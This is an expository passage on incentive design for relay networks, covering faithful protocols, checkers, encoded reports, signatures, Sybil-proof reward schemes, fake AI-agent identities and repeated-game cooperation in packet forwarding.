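All three are statements about an ex post Nash equilibrium, so they assume the other participants follow the protocol. If all three hold in the same equilibrium, the protocol is a faithful implementation.

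Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié (2004), in *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms*, describe the idea more informally. The designer of a faithful system can give users its program, tell them "Feel free to modify this client as you see fit", and prove that they can't do better than run it unchanged. They add that designers should state which parts of the system they expect users to leave alone. The effort of rewriting a program gives it some protection, but one user can publish an altered version that everybody else can easily install.

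A relay can use one deviation to hide another, so checking each kind of action separately isn't enough. If a relay drops another relay's cost report but still uses it in its calculations, the results show that it received the report. If it also leaves the report out of its calculations, they don't. Shneidman and Parkes therefore use stronger versions of two of the properties. *Strong communication compatibility* means that a relay can't gain by mishandling messages, whatever it does in its own calculations and reports. *Strong algorithm compatibility* means that it can't gain by computing falsely, whatever it does with messages and reports.

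With these, they prove that a protocol is faithful if truthful reporting would be a dominant strategy under a trusted centre:

1. Assume that every participant except relay i follows the protocol.
2. By the two strong properties, relay i can't gain by mishandling messages or calculations, whatever cost it reports. It therefore handles both as the protocol asks.
3. Relay i still has to choose which cost to report. Because everything else runs correctly, its report has the same effect as it would have under a trusted centre.
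4. Under a trusted centre, the truth was its best report whatever the others reported, so the truth is its best report here too.

Because of step 1, the proof covers only the case where the others comply.

### Checkers and a bank

In Shneidman and Parkes's example, network X sends packets to network Z through networks D and C, which cost 1 each. The best route that avoids C costs 5, so C's VCG price is 1 + (5 − 2) = 4 per packet. The original mechanism prevents a network from raising its own income by altering price messages. But X calculates its own bill and could save 3 per packet by recording C's price as 1.

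Shneidman and Parkes make each network's neighbours its *checkers*. When a network X receives a message about routes or prices, it has to forward a copy to all its neighbours, which repeat the calculation X is supposed to do. A trusted bank then asks X and its checkers for a hash of their results. If the hashes differ, the bank restarts the phase. No traffic flows until the hashes match, and Shneidman and Parkes assume that every network badly wants it to flow.

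Suppose X has three neighbours, and one of them sends it a message. If X forwards a false version to the other two, they will calculate from that version while the sender calculates from the original. Their results will differ, so the bank will notice a mismatch whichever result X reports. The same happens if X drops the message.

Detecting an invented message or route takes a little more work. Each price carries a tag naming the neighbour whose message last changed it, and an invented message leaves tags that don't match. A false route is caught because one of X's neighbours is always on the true cheapest path and knows its cost from a list of everyone's costs that the networks agreed on beforehand. That neighbour will reject the false route even if X's other neighbours believe it.

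The networks first agree on the list of costs, then on the routes and prices, and only then carry traffic. The bank certifies each phase before the next begins, so a network can't prepare a fraud in one phase and complete it in another. This also lets the designer treat the phases separately, which makes the proof much shorter. With four possible manipulations in each of three phases, there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 ways to combine them across the whole protocol, but only 15 within each phase, or 45 in total.

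Once traffic flows, restarting is no longer a convenient penalty, so the bank compares payments with the checkers' tables and fines a cheating network slightly more than it would have gained.

Shneidman simulated the repaired protocol on historical maps of the Internet and found that all this forwarding made networks handle between 2 and 100 times as many messages as under the original. Networks with many neighbours had the largest increases, because they have to copy each message to every neighbour. Capping the number of neighbours for the largest networks reduced the range to between 2 and 10 times, without seriously damaging connectivity. Shneidman acknowledges that neither version could run on a live network, because both assume that costs and links never change.

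The bank does less than a trusted centre would, since it only compares results and moves money. But the scheme still needs a party that every participant trusts, and Shneidman and Parkes leave open whether the networks could run the bank themselves.

### A check binds only if the checkers comply

Suppose getting a packet to Z is worth 10 to X before X pays C. The table shows X's utility per packet when its checkers do their job and when they just copy the price that X recorded.

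| | Checkers recalculate | Checkers copy X's price |
|---|---|---|
| **X records 4** | 6 | 6 |
| **X records 1** | 0 | 9 |

If the checkers recalculate, a false price stops the traffic, so X does better by recording the true one. If they copy, the false price matches everywhere and X keeps the 3. Honesty is X's best choice only when the checkers recalculate, so it isn't a dominant strategy.

The bank can tell whether the results agree but not whether they are correct. If every checker recorded a price of 5 by mistake, X would do better to record 5 as well, since 5 per packet is more than it would get from no traffic.

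Shneidman and Parkes expect the checkers to comply because a checker has nothing to gain from covering up X's fraud. That is enough if checking has no cost and checkers have the slight goodwill that the theory assumes. But the networks' utility in this model includes only payments and the cost of carrying traffic, not the cost of computing. X sends its updated tables to all its neighbours, so a checker already has X's answer before it starts computing. If X is honest, a checker that copies the answer sends the bank the same hash as one that does the computation.

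If checking took even a little effort, the equilibrium would therefore break, because every checker would copy instead and X could then cheat safely. The bank could restore the incentive to check by planting errors for the checkers to find, as a client can do with a paid checker.

One diligent checker is enough to deter X from altering a message, because its recalculation will produce a different hash and stop the traffic. Shneidman defines a guarantee of this kind, the *k-partial ex post Nash equilibrium*, in which following the protocol is best as long as at least k other participants follow it too. He proves it with k = 1 for a protocol that a group uses to reach a joint decision. This assumes much less than universal compliance, but X still has to believe that the one diligent participant exists.

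Making everyone start again also penalizes the whole group, as losing the bonus does in Border's teams, so honest networks lose as much as the one that cheated.

### Hiding a report from the relay that carries it

Checkers can repeat a relay's work only if they have its inputs, but sometimes no one but the relay sees them. *Distributed Games* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1999) gives the example of an auction in which a bid travels through a rival bidder.

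Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidder 1 values the item at 10 and relays a bid of 8 from bidder 3, while bidder 2 sends the seller a bid of 5 directly. If bidder 1 forwards the 8, it wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If it changes the 8 to 1, it wins, pays only 5 and gains 5.

Monderer and Tennenholtz remove this temptation by splitting each report in two. For a one-bit report, the sender draws a random bit and sends it along one path. It sends a second bit along another path that shares no relays with the first. The second bit is 0 if the report equals the random bit and 1 if it doesn't. Each bit alone is as random as a coin toss, but the seller can combine the two to recover the report. A relay can still flip the bit it carries, but it can't tell whether this turns a high bid into a low one or the reverse.

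If high and low bids are equally likely, this blind tampering doesn't change the chance of a high rival bid. But if three quarters of bids were high, a relay that sent a random bit would reduce that chance from 75% to 50%. Using two bits, and letting three of the four combinations stand for a high bid, solves this because a random combination then also means a high bid 75% of the time.

*Mechanism design and communication networks* (Renou and Tomala, 2012) extends this approach to networks whose links may carry messages in only one direction. In its main example, a designer wants to choose whichever of two options, *a* or *b*, agent 2 prefers. Agent 2 can reach the designer only through agent 1, which always prefers *a*. Agent 3 can send messages to agent 2 and to the designer. Agents 1 and 3 assign probability one third to agent 2 preferring *a*.

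1. Agent 3 draws a *key*, a random number between 0 and 1, and sends it to agent 2 and the designer. Say it is 0.7.
2. Agent 2 draws a *pseudo-type*, a random number that represents its wish. The number is below one third if it wants a, and one third or above if it wants b. Say it wants a and draws 0.2.
3. Agent 2 adds the key to the pseudo-type, subtracting 1 if the sum reaches 1. It gets 0.9 and sends this to agent 1.
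4. Agent 1 forwards 0.9. The designer subtracts the key, gets 0.2, and chooses a.

If agent 2 had wanted b and drawn 0.6, the sum would have been 1.3, so the agent would have sent 0.3. The designer would have subtracted 0.7 to get −0.4, added 1 to get 0.6, and chosen b.

Agent 1 would like every message to make the designer choose a, but it doesn't know the key. If it sends 0.5 instead of 0.9, the designer will choose a only if the key is between one sixth and one half, which is a third of all possible keys. With a key of 0.7, for example, the result would be 0.8, and the designer would choose b. Agent 1's chance of getting a is one third whether it forwards the message or sends any other number, because every key is still equally likely after it sees the 0.9.

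This makes agent 1 indifferent but gives it no reason to forward the message. If it sends a made-up number, agent 2 gets the option it wants only five times in nine, and agent 1 loses nothing. A relay would tamper if forwarding took slightly more effort than making up a number, or if it disliked agent 2, so the designer is again relying on the relay's goodwill.

Forwarding isn't a dominant strategy either, because agent 1's indifference depends on agent 3 choosing the key at random. If agent 3 always used 0.7, agent 1 could send 0.8 every time. The designer would get 0.1 and choose a.

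### Which networks are connected well enough?

Renou and Tomala ask which networks let a designer achieve through relays everything it could achieve if all the agents reported to it directly and privately. A *social choice function* is a rule that turns the agents' private information into an outcome. It is incentive compatible if, under direct reporting, no agent expects to gain by lying when the others tell the truth.

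Their answer depends on two properties of the network. It is *strongly connected* if every agent can get messages to the designer, directly or through other agents, following the direction of the links. It is *weakly 2-connected* if every agent has either a direct link to the designer or two paths to it that share no other agent. These paths may run against the direction of the links. In the example, agent 2's second path goes through agent 3, even though agent 2 can't send agent 3 anything. The path is still useful because agent 3 can send agent 2 a key along it.

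The theorem is that a network allows the designer to implement every incentive-compatible rule if and only if it has both properties. This holds across either of the following classes of situations:

- All the agents agree on the odds of one another's private information, one agent's information reveals nothing about another's, and each agent's preferences depend only on its own information.
- There is some *worst outcome*, which every agent likes less than any other outcome.

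"Implement" means that at least one Bayesian equilibrium produces the outcome the rule requires. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each agent does best on average by following its instructions, given its beliefs about the others' information and provided the others follow theirs. This is weaker than the ex post equilibrium of the routing repair.

Removing agent 3 from the example shows why two paths are necessary. Everything the designer learns then comes from agent 1. For the rule to work, some of agent 1's messages must lead the designer to choose a and others to choose b. But agent 1 prefers a, so it will always send a message that leads to a, whatever agent 2 told it. Coding agent 2's report doesn't help, because the designer has no other information to decode it with. The restaurant that sees a supplier's price list only through the supplier's own agent is in the same position.

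More complicated networks may need a key to hide another key. Suppose agent 3 can't reach the designer directly and its key of 0.7 also has to travel through agent 1, which could then decode agent 2's message. Agent 5, which has a direct link to the designer, can draw a second key of 0.5 and send it to the designer and to agent 4. Agent 4 adds the two keys to get 1.2, subtracts 1, and sends 0.2 to agent 1. Agent 1 subtracts agent 2's 0.9 from this, adds 1, and passes on 0.3. The designer subtracts 0.3 from 0.5 and recovers agent 2's pseudo-type of 0.2.

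In these examples, an agent can gain by altering a message if the conditions on beliefs and preferences don't hold. Suppose agent 1 prefers b but thinks that agent 2 wants a with probability two thirds. Forwarding gives agent 1 b only a third of the time by its own estimate, but a made-up number gives it b two thirds of the time. Or suppose agent 1 always wants the opposite of what agent 2 wants. It never gets what it wants by forwarding, but it does four times in nine by making up a number.

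If there is a worst outcome, the designer can drop these conditions, because it can threaten to impose that outcome if it detects tampering. Agent 3 now sends a list of, say, 100 keys to both agent 2 and the designer. Agent 2 picks one key at random, uses it to encode its report, and replaces that key on the list with the encoded report. It then sends the whole list to the designer through agent 1, without revealing which entry it changed. The designer compares the two lists. If they differ in exactly one place, it decodes that entry. Otherwise, it imposes the worst outcome on everybody.

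If agent 1 alters one entry, the lists will differ in two places unless it picks the coded report, which has a 1% chance of happening. Tampering that would gain it 50 if unnoticed then gains it at most 0.5 on average, so a loss of 1 from the worst outcome is enough to make agent 1 strictly prefer to forward the list unaltered. However, an honest agent 2 suffers along with agent 1 when the designer carries out the threat. Agent 2 also has to keep its choice of key secret, so forwarding is still not dominant.

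Relays that respond to incentives are easier to deal with than hostile ones. Renou and Tomala compare their result, which requires two separate paths, with research on secure messages, which assumes that some relays will do whatever damage they can. That research requires four separate paths when one relay is hostile and messages travel only towards the receiver. Two paths are no longer enough if a relay wants to do damage for its own sake.

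### What digital signatures add

Renou and Tomala's agents share no secrets and can't recognise one another's messages. Suppose instead that bidder 3 in the auction digitally signs its bid, and the seller already knows how to verify the signature. Bidder 1 can still replace the 8 with a 1, but it can't forge bidder 3's signature for the new bid, so the seller will detect the alteration.

Feigenbaum and colleagues suggested something similar for Internet routing. In a passage Shneidman quotes, they write that all forms of cheating would be detectable if networks signed every message they sent and verified every one they received. Shneidman and Parkes chose checkers instead, mostly to avoid the extra computing and infrastructure. They still sign messages to and from the bank, because these pass through networks that have an incentive to change the bills.

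If only bidder 3 signs its bid, the seller can tell that the bid was changed on the way, but not who changed it. If every relay also signs what it passes on and keeps the signed copy it received, the seller can compare the copies to find where the change happened.

However, bidder 1 can simply throw the bid away. The seller then sees only bids of 10 and 5, and bidder 1 pays 5, as if it had altered the bid successfully. A missing message has no signature to check, so the seller can't tell whether bidder 3 sent a bid.

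The designer can sometimes remove a relay's incentive to withhold messages. In the choice between a and b, it could choose b whenever no signed message arrives. Agent 1, which prefers a, would then gain nothing by withholding a message. But this works only because the designer knows what agent 1 prefers. If agent 1 might prefer either option, any default would reward a relay that prefers that default for withholding messages.

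A second path protects more reliably against withholding. Bidder 3 can send signed copies of its bid through both bidder 1 and bidder 2, and the seller needs to receive only one. Renou and Tomala show that in this auction the seller could do without signatures by using the higher of the two reported versions. If bidder 1 reports 3 instead of 8, the seller still uses the 8 from bidder 2. If bidder 1 reports 9, it pays 9 and gains 1 instead of 2.

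Both methods, however, depend on what bidder 2 does. If bidder 2 drops its copy, bidder 1 gains 3 by dropping its own. If bidder 2 forwards its copy, the seller will get the bid anyway, and bidder 1 gains nothing by forwarding a second one. If forwarding costs bidder 1 anything, it will prefer to leave the job to bidder 2, which may prefer to leave it to bidder 1. The seller therefore still has to pay for delivery, and showing who delivered is difficult.

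Signatures are most useful when a relay is supposed to pass something on unchanged. If the supplier's agent turns a signed price list into a shortlist, the shortlist is a new message that the original signature doesn't cover. The restaurant can ask for the signed list as well and compare the two, but then it has to do the work of checking the agent. Even then, the signature proves only who wrote the list, and the prices may be out of date or may never have been true.

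## What if passing work on creates a rival or rewards fake identities?

Suppose every relay signs what it passes on, so the client can see who passed a task to whom, and suppose passing a task on uses no resources. The theorem about untraceable failures no longer applies, but an agent can still gain by breaking the protocol. If the agent could do the task itself, everyone it tells about the task becomes a rival for the reward. The agent can also earn more by posing as several links in the chain if the client pays every link.

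A 2009 contest shows both temptations. DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and challenged teams to locate them. An MIT team won in just under nine hours, after recruiting almost 4,400 people in about a day and a half. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team set aside 4,000 dollars for each balloon. The finder got 2,000, the person who recruited the finder got 1,000, that person's recruiter got 500, and so on up the chain.

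The team needed to pay recruiters because new searchers compete with old ones. Suppose ten people are looking for a balloon, and each is equally likely to be the one who finds it. If only the finder gets a reward, of 2,000, each expects 200. If one of them, Ann, recruits five friends, there are fifteen equally likely finders, and her expected reward falls to 133. An extra 1,000 whenever one of her recruits finds the balloon raises it to 467, so she is better off telling them.

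But the same payments also reward people for inventing recruits. Suppose Bob finds a balloon. If he reports it himself, he gets 2,000. If he first signs up an imaginary friend, Carol, and reports the balloon in her name, he gets 2,000 as Carol and 1,000 as her recruiter, for a total of 3,000. A second imaginary friend would add 500 and a third 250, so with enough names he could collect almost the whole 4,000. If a real person had recruited Bob, her reward would fall from 1,000 to 500 when he added Carol.

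Pickard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found no successful case in their data and suggest that the contest may have been too short for people to spot the opportunity.

Carol is a *Sybil identity*, a false identity that an agent creates to pose as several agents. A reward scheme is *Sybil-proof* if no agent can gain by creating one.

### Why no reward scheme makes honesty dominant

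Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons*, found the same conflict in Bitcoin. A payer sends a payment to a few computers, which are supposed to pass it on to the rest of the network. The computers then race to authorise the payment by solving a puzzle, and the winner collects a fee. A computer that keeps the payment to itself has no competition for that fee. If every computer did this, payments would be very slow, because a single machine at the time would have needed about 60 days to do what the whole network did in ten minutes.

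In their model, the client sends a job to t agents, called seeds. Each seed can pass it to d children, each child can pass it to d children of its own, and so on for H levels. For each child, an agent decides whether to pass the job on and how many fake names to add to the chain first. The agent knows only how many names are above its own, and signatures prevent it from removing any.

Once the agents have spread the job, everyone who knows about it has the same chance of completing it first. Fake names don't improve that chance, because solving the puzzle takes computing power. The client then rewards the names on the winner's chain according to their position and the length of the chain.

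The theorem is that if the trees have at least three levels, no reward scheme makes it a dominant strategy for every agent in the first three levels to pass the job on and add no fake names. Let W > 0 be the winner's reward in a chain of two names, and let M be the middle name's reward in a chain of three.

1. Consider an agent on the second level, and let k be the number of informed agents that aren't below it, including itself. If it tells nobody, it expects W/k. If it tells its d children and they tell nobody else, it expects (W + dM)/(k + d). Passing the job on can be dominant only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which requires M ≥ W/k. The client must therefore pay something for the middle name.
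2. Now consider a seed, and suppose that no other agent passes the job on. The seed's children behave as follows. A child that sees one name above its own adds a fake name if it wins. A child that sees two names above its own adds none. Either way, the winning chain has three names.
3. If the seed is honest and a child wins, the names belong to the seed, the child and the child again. The seed gets the reward for the first name.
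4. If the seed adds a fake name and a child wins, the names belong to the seed, the seed again and the child. The seed gets the same reward for the first name, plus M.
5. The same number of agents know about the job in both cases, so everybody's chance of winning is the same too. The seed therefore does better by adding the fake name, and honesty is not dominant.

The children's behaviour seems contrived, but because of it, the client can't discourage fake names by paying less for longer chains. The chain here has three names whether or not the seed cheats, and the client can't tell who owns the middle one.

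### Rewards that work if agents expect others to reason

Because dominance is impossible, Babaioff and colleagues settle for iterated removal of dominated strategies. Their *almost-uniform* scheme sets a maximum chain length L and a relay reward β. In a chain of h names, the winner gets

1 + β(L − h + 1),

and every other name gets β. If the chain has more than L names, nobody gets anything. The total is always 1 + βL, however long the chain is.

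Suppose β = 1 and L = 3. A winner in a chain of two gets 3. It gains nothing by adding a fake name, because it then gets 2 for one name and 1 for the other. A relay can gain from a fake name, because two names earn it 2 instead of 1 when an agent below it wins. But the extra name takes one of the three places in the chain, so the job reaches fewer agents below the relay.

The table shows what a seed with three children expects under this scheme. Each child also has three children and passes the job on if there is room in the chain.

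| Informed agents, not counting those below the seed | Seed passes the job on honestly | Seed adds a fake name for each child | Seed tells nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the seed) | 1.23 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

A seed with no outside competition should keep the job to itself. With more competition, it is unlikely to win alone, so it does better with many agents below it who might win on its behalf.

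With fifteen seeds, the removal of dominated strategies takes two rounds:

1. Telling nobody goes first. Even if no other seed passes the job on, a seed expects 0.27 by keeping quiet and 0.56 by telling its children and adding a fake name for each. Agents on the second level also do better by telling their children.
2. Every seed now tells at least its three children. A seed therefore knows that at least 57 agents outside its own branch, counting itself, have the job. Its own children will also pass the job on if they can. It expects 0.23 by being honest and 0.17 by adding the fake names, so it is honest.

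The second round depends on the first because the seed needs to believe that its children are rational. If it thought they would tell nobody, it would expect 0.39 from honesty and 0.56 from adding the fake names.

For longer chains, the proof requires at least three children per agent, seven seeds, and 2/β + 6 other agents that already know about the job. Under these conditions, full propagation without fake names survives regardless of the order in which dominated strategies are removed, and for one order it is the only strategy that survives. The client can choose between paying more and contacting more agents. For chains of up to nine names, β = 1 requires 15 seeds and a total reward of 10, while β = 1/9 requires 31 seeds and a total reward of 2.

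The *hybrid* scheme avoids most of this trade-off. It gives seven seeds a relay reward of 1 but limits their chains to 1 + log_d H names. The other seeds get a relay reward of 1/H and can use all H levels. The short chains cost little and create enough competition for these other seeds.

Suppose there are 15 seeds, three children per agent and nine levels. The seven short trees contain 91 agents, well above the 24 outside agents that the other eight seeds need. Those eight seeds then spread the job to 78,728 agents. The client pays 4 if the winner is in a short tree and 2 if it is in a long one, so the expected payment is only slightly more than 2. In general, the expected payment is at most 3, and the maximum is 2 + log H.

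The paper's introduction says that 14 seeds are enough, but its formal theorem requires 15. The proof supports the larger number because, with a relay reward of 1, the seven short-chain seeds need eight other informed agents, and a total of 14 seeds would leave only seven.

Even with 15 seeds, the scheme guarantees only that the job reaches 8/15 of the network, because most agents below the seven short-chain seeds never hear about it. With 70 seeds, the guarantee rises to 90%. The model also assumes that every agent has the same number of children and the same chance of winning.

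### Letting relays choose their cut, or compete for it

A client could also let each relay decide how much of the reward to keep. *Maximal Information Propagation via Lotteries* (Chen and Li, 2021) starts with a lottery for 1 dollar among everyone who has heard about it. If ten people know, each expects to win 10 cents. If one of them tells five friends who agree to hand over any winnings, that person expects 6/15 of the dollar, or 40 cents. But the friends have no reason to tell anyone else unless they can keep something, so the person gains by leaving them a share.

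Fake names are pointless in this market because a relay that wants more can just keep more. Chen and Li prove that everyone keeping the minimum and telling all their friends is a Nash equilibrium if the network is a tree in which each person has at least three friends to tell.

Competition between routes can also discourage fake names. *Transaction Propagation on Permissionless Blockchains* (Ersoy, Ren and colleagues, 2017) divides a fixed fee among the relays and the computer that authorises the payment. Suppose the fee is 100 and the first relay's share is 25%. With one relay, the relay gets 25 and the authoriser gets 75. If the relay adds a fake name, it gets 25 under one name and 18.75 under the other, and the authoriser's share falls to 56.25. An authoriser that has also received the payment through a different route with only one relay will choose that route, and the relay that added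 the fake name will get nothing.

This discourages fake names only if the relay risks losing to another route. If the only other route has two more relays, the relay can safely add one fake name. If there is no other route, Ersoy and colleagues prove that no division of the fee can both reward every relay and discourage fake names.

### When the relay cannot do the job itself

A relay that doesn't know the answer to a question creates no rival by passing it on. This is the setting of *query incentive networks*, introduced by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a question travels from person to person until it reaches someone who can answer it. Fake identities are the only remaining problem in this setting, and a reward scheme can make honesty a dominant strategy.

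Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, do this with rewards that shrink as the chain grows. In a chain of n people, the person in position j gets

(1 − α)^(j−1) × α^(n−j) × δ,

where δ is the most that the client will pay in total and α is a number between 0 and ½. With δ = 100 and α = 0.4, the rewards are as follows.

| Names in the chain | First name | Second name | Third name |
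|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | 36 |

Someone who answers directly gets 100, and would still get 100 (40 + 60) after adding a fake name. A relay that gets 40 in a chain of two would likewise still get 40 (16 + 24). One fake name therefore never helps, and two make things worse, because a chain of three pays only 76 in total.

A person without the answer earns nothing unless somebody further along has it, so asking everyone is also a dominant strategy. This assumes asking is free. If δ is $100, the first person in a chain of ten gets less than 3 cents, so even a small cost would stop the question there.

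### When the client chooses who wins

In a *diffusion auction*, a seller knows only a few buyers and relies on them to invite others. Every invitation creates a rival bidder, so the seller has to reward buyers for inviting others. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) shows how VCG payments can reward fake identities. In its example, the best bid is 30 without a certain buyer and 90 with the people that buyer invites. VCG pays the buyer the difference of 60. If the buyer adds a fake identity to the chain of invitations, each identity gets 60, because removing either one would reduce the best bid to 30.

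The seller could avoid fake names by ignoring all invitations and selling only to buyers it already knows, but it would then miss better offers. Chen and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if an auction is Sybil-proof, never loses the seller money, and never leaves an honest buyer worse off. For any such auction and any fraction, however small, there is a network in which the item goes to someone who values it at less than that fraction of the highest value any buyer places on it. This is a worst case, and in simulations with 100 honest buyers, the paper's two Sybil-proof auctions came close to the best possible result on average.

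A lottery can do better in some of the bad cases. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first considers buyers in a single line, each invited by the one before, with values between 0 and 1. Each buyer after the first wins with a probability equal to the amount by which their bid exceeds the highest earlier bid. The first buyer wins the rest of the time. A later buyer who wins pays the first buyer the average of the winning bid and the highest earlier bid.

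In their example, buyers a, b, c and d value the item at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Buyer a wins with probability 0.2, c with probability 0.2 and d with probability 0.6, and b never wins. The winner's value averages 0.72, while a standard diffusion auction would give the item to a, whose value is 0.2. Buyer a expects a profit of 0.52, because it receives 0.3 when c wins and 0.7 when d wins. If a added a fake buyer with a bid of 0.5, its expected profit would fall to 0.475.

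Bidding honestly, inviting others and using only one name is a dominant strategy here. This doesn't contradict the theorem about chains of three, because the seller controls each buyer's chance of winning. In the Bitcoin race, every newcomer reduces everyone else's chance, but here c still wins with probability 0.2 after inviting d. Buyer d's chance comes entirely from a, who is paid for giving it up.

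However, c gains nothing by inviting d, so it will do so only if it has a little goodwill. The seller also receives no money when the buyers form a single line, although an extension to other networks can bring in some revenue. The lottery works well only if the best buyer's value is a reasonable fraction of the maximum possible value, which the seller has to know in advance. If the first buyer values the item at 0 and the second at 0.01, the second wins only 1% of the time.

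### When an extra identity costs almost nothing

A client can tolerate a scheme that rewards fake names if creating them costs enough. In the balloon contest, a registration fee of 1,000 dollars would have stopped Bob from inventing Carol. With a fee of 300 dollars, he would have invented two friends but not a third, who would have earned him only 250. With no fee, even a tenth would have been worth adding, because it would have earned him about 2 dollars.

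AI agents are close to that last case. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an operator can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no extra cost. People can use a fingerprint or other biological evidence to prove they are distinct individuals, but an agent has no body to check. According to the paper, no current standard guarantees that agents that appear separate really are.

Checking each agent's credentials doesn't solve this, because a single adversary can run many agents that each have a valid identity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this as a threat. *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack in which someone registers thousands of agents with a coordinator that uses the A2A standard, by forging the cards that describe them. Large numbers of agents with few owners already exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that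 security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. This isn't proof of fraud, since one person can have good reasons to run many agents.

Copies can also break the Bitcoin model's assumption that extra names don't improve an agent's chance of getting the reward. If a client picks one of ten registered agents at random, each has a 10% chance. An owner who registers nine copies of its agent raises its chance to 10/19, or about 53%. The assumption still holds if the agents must race and each copy needs its own computing power.

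One way to make fake identities harder to create is to tie each agent's identity to its owner. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes linking every agent's identity to a person or company that has passed an identity check. In *SAGA* (2025), only users can register agents, so an agent that copies itself can't register the copy, which has to use the original's identity and permissions. SAGA also requires every agent to have a unique registration, and claims that this prevents Sybil attacks. But one user can still register several agents unless the provider limits how many each user can have.

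Checking who owns each agent would let a client pay each owner only once per chain, however many of that owner's agents are in it. Bob would then earn nothing extra for Carol. The client would still have to pay Ann to tell her friends, because they would compete with her as much as before.

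## Can repeated dealings replace payment and proof?

The schemes so far pay relays for forwarding or take money from them when they fail to. Agents that will need each other again can sometimes do without fees, because each can refuse to forward for one that has refused to forward for it.

### Two agents that relay for each other

Suppose that in every round, A and B each have a task that only the other can forward. Forwarding a task lowers an agent's utility by 4, and having its own task forwarded raises it by 10. Neither agent pays the other. The table shows A's utility in a single round.

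| | B forwards | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A forwards** | 6 | −4 |
| **A refuses** | 10 | 0 |

If they meet only once, refusing is a dominant strategy, because it leaves A better off by 4 whatever B does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each ends up with 0 but would have had 6 if neither had refused.

Now suppose they meet again and again, and each forwards until the other refuses once, then never forwards for it again. Let w be the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It is below 1 if the partner might leave, or if the agent prefers to have its benefits sooner. If both keep forwarding, A gets

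6 + 6w + 6w² + … = 6/(1 − w).

If A refuses, it gets 10 now and nothing afterwards. Forwarding is therefore at least as good when

6/(1 − w) ≥ 10, or w ≥ 0.4.

The threshold is the cost divided by the benefit. If w reflects only the chance of another round, a 40% chance after each round is enough. The threat to stop is also credible, since neither agent gains by forwarding for a partner that will never forward again. The two strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

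Forwarding still isn't dominant, because if B always refuses, A loses 4 each time it forwards and gets nothing back. Always refusing isn't dominant either when w is above 0.4, because it gives up the gains from a partner that would have reciprocated. Axelrod (1984) states the general result in *The Evolution of Cooperation*: if the future matters enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does. A has to choose in the first round, before it has seen how B behaves, and the right choice depends on B's strategy. Both always refusing is also an equilibrium.

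### When the favour has to come back through others

In a network, an agent often needs help from a different agent than the one it helps. Félegyházi, Hubaux and Buttyán (2006), in *Nash Equilibria of Packet Forwarding Strategies in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, asked whether radio nodes would forward packets without any incentive scheme. In their basic model, each node sends traffic along one fixed route. In every period it chooses what fraction of other nodes' traffic to forward, seeing only what fraction of its own traffic arrived in the previous period. A node that plays *tit-for-tat* forwards everything in the first period, then matches the fraction of its own traffic that arrived in the previous period.

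A node has a reason to forward only if its refusal can come back to hurt it. Suppose A forwards for C, C forwards for B, and B forwards for A. If A drops C's packets, C drops B's in the next period, and B drops A's in the one after that. Félegyházi and colleagues call such a circle a *dependency loop*, and prove three results:

- A forwarding node that is in no loop does best by forwarding nothing, whatever the others do.
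- It is always an equilibrium for every node to forward nothing.
- Forwarding everything is a node's best strategy if every sender it serves is in a loop that leads back to it, all the other forwarding nodes play tit-for-tat, and the node's discounted benefit is large enough.

If the cost is 4 and the benefit is 10, the last condition becomes 10wⁿ⁻¹ > 4 for a loop of n nodes that each serve one sender. For two nodes, this is the same threshold as before.

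| Nodes in the loop | w must be above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

A node that serves more senders needs more patience. If it serves two, each of which also forwards for it directly, w must be above 0.8. If it serves three, no weight is enough, because it would spend 12 in each period for a benefit of 10.

Félegyházi and colleagues then generated 1,000 random networks whose nodes didn't move. In none of them did every forwarding node have a loop through every sender it served. That condition is sufficient but not necessary for cooperation, and they leave open what happens in networks that only partly meet it. A more damaging result is that most networks contained at least one forwarding node with no loop at all, unless each node sent traffic along many routes. Such a node refuses to forward, so the nodes that depend on it refuse too, and the refusals spread.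 When nodes had more routes, most of them escaped these refusals, so groups of nodes could still cooperate.

A chain of relays usually has no loops. The restaurant needs its supplier's agent to pass on a request, but that agent may never need the restaurant to pass on anything. Without a fee, the agent does better by dropping the request, however often the restaurant asks. The fee makes the dependence mutual. Félegyházi and colleagues likewise conclude that incentive schemes should restore the balance between nodes, for example by paying those that contribute more.

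### What changes when the nodes move

If nodes move around, a node that refuses to forward another's packet may later need that node to forward one of its own. *Equilibrium Analysis of Packet Forwarding Strategies in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (Félegyházi, Hubaux and Buttyán, 2003) begins with nodes on a ring. In each step, every node sends one packet through its neighbour, and then all the nodes change places at random. Each node counts how many of its own packets have arrived and how many it has forwarded for others, and it stops forwarding when the second count exceeds the first.

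If A drops a packet, the packet's sender drops one in the next step, the node whose packet was dropped then drops another, and so on until a node drops one of A's packets. Because the nodes move at random, this happens even without loops, and in a ring of 100 nodes it takes 99 steps on average. Félegyházi and colleagues prove that if all the others follow this version of tit-for-tat, a node does best by always forwarding.

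The proof assumes that nodes care only about their average payoff over an endless game, so a punishment that arrives 99 steps late deters them as much as an immediate one. The delay weakens the deterrent for an agent that discounts the future. With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 10, a single refusal is unprofitable in this ring only if the discount factor w is at least 0.985.

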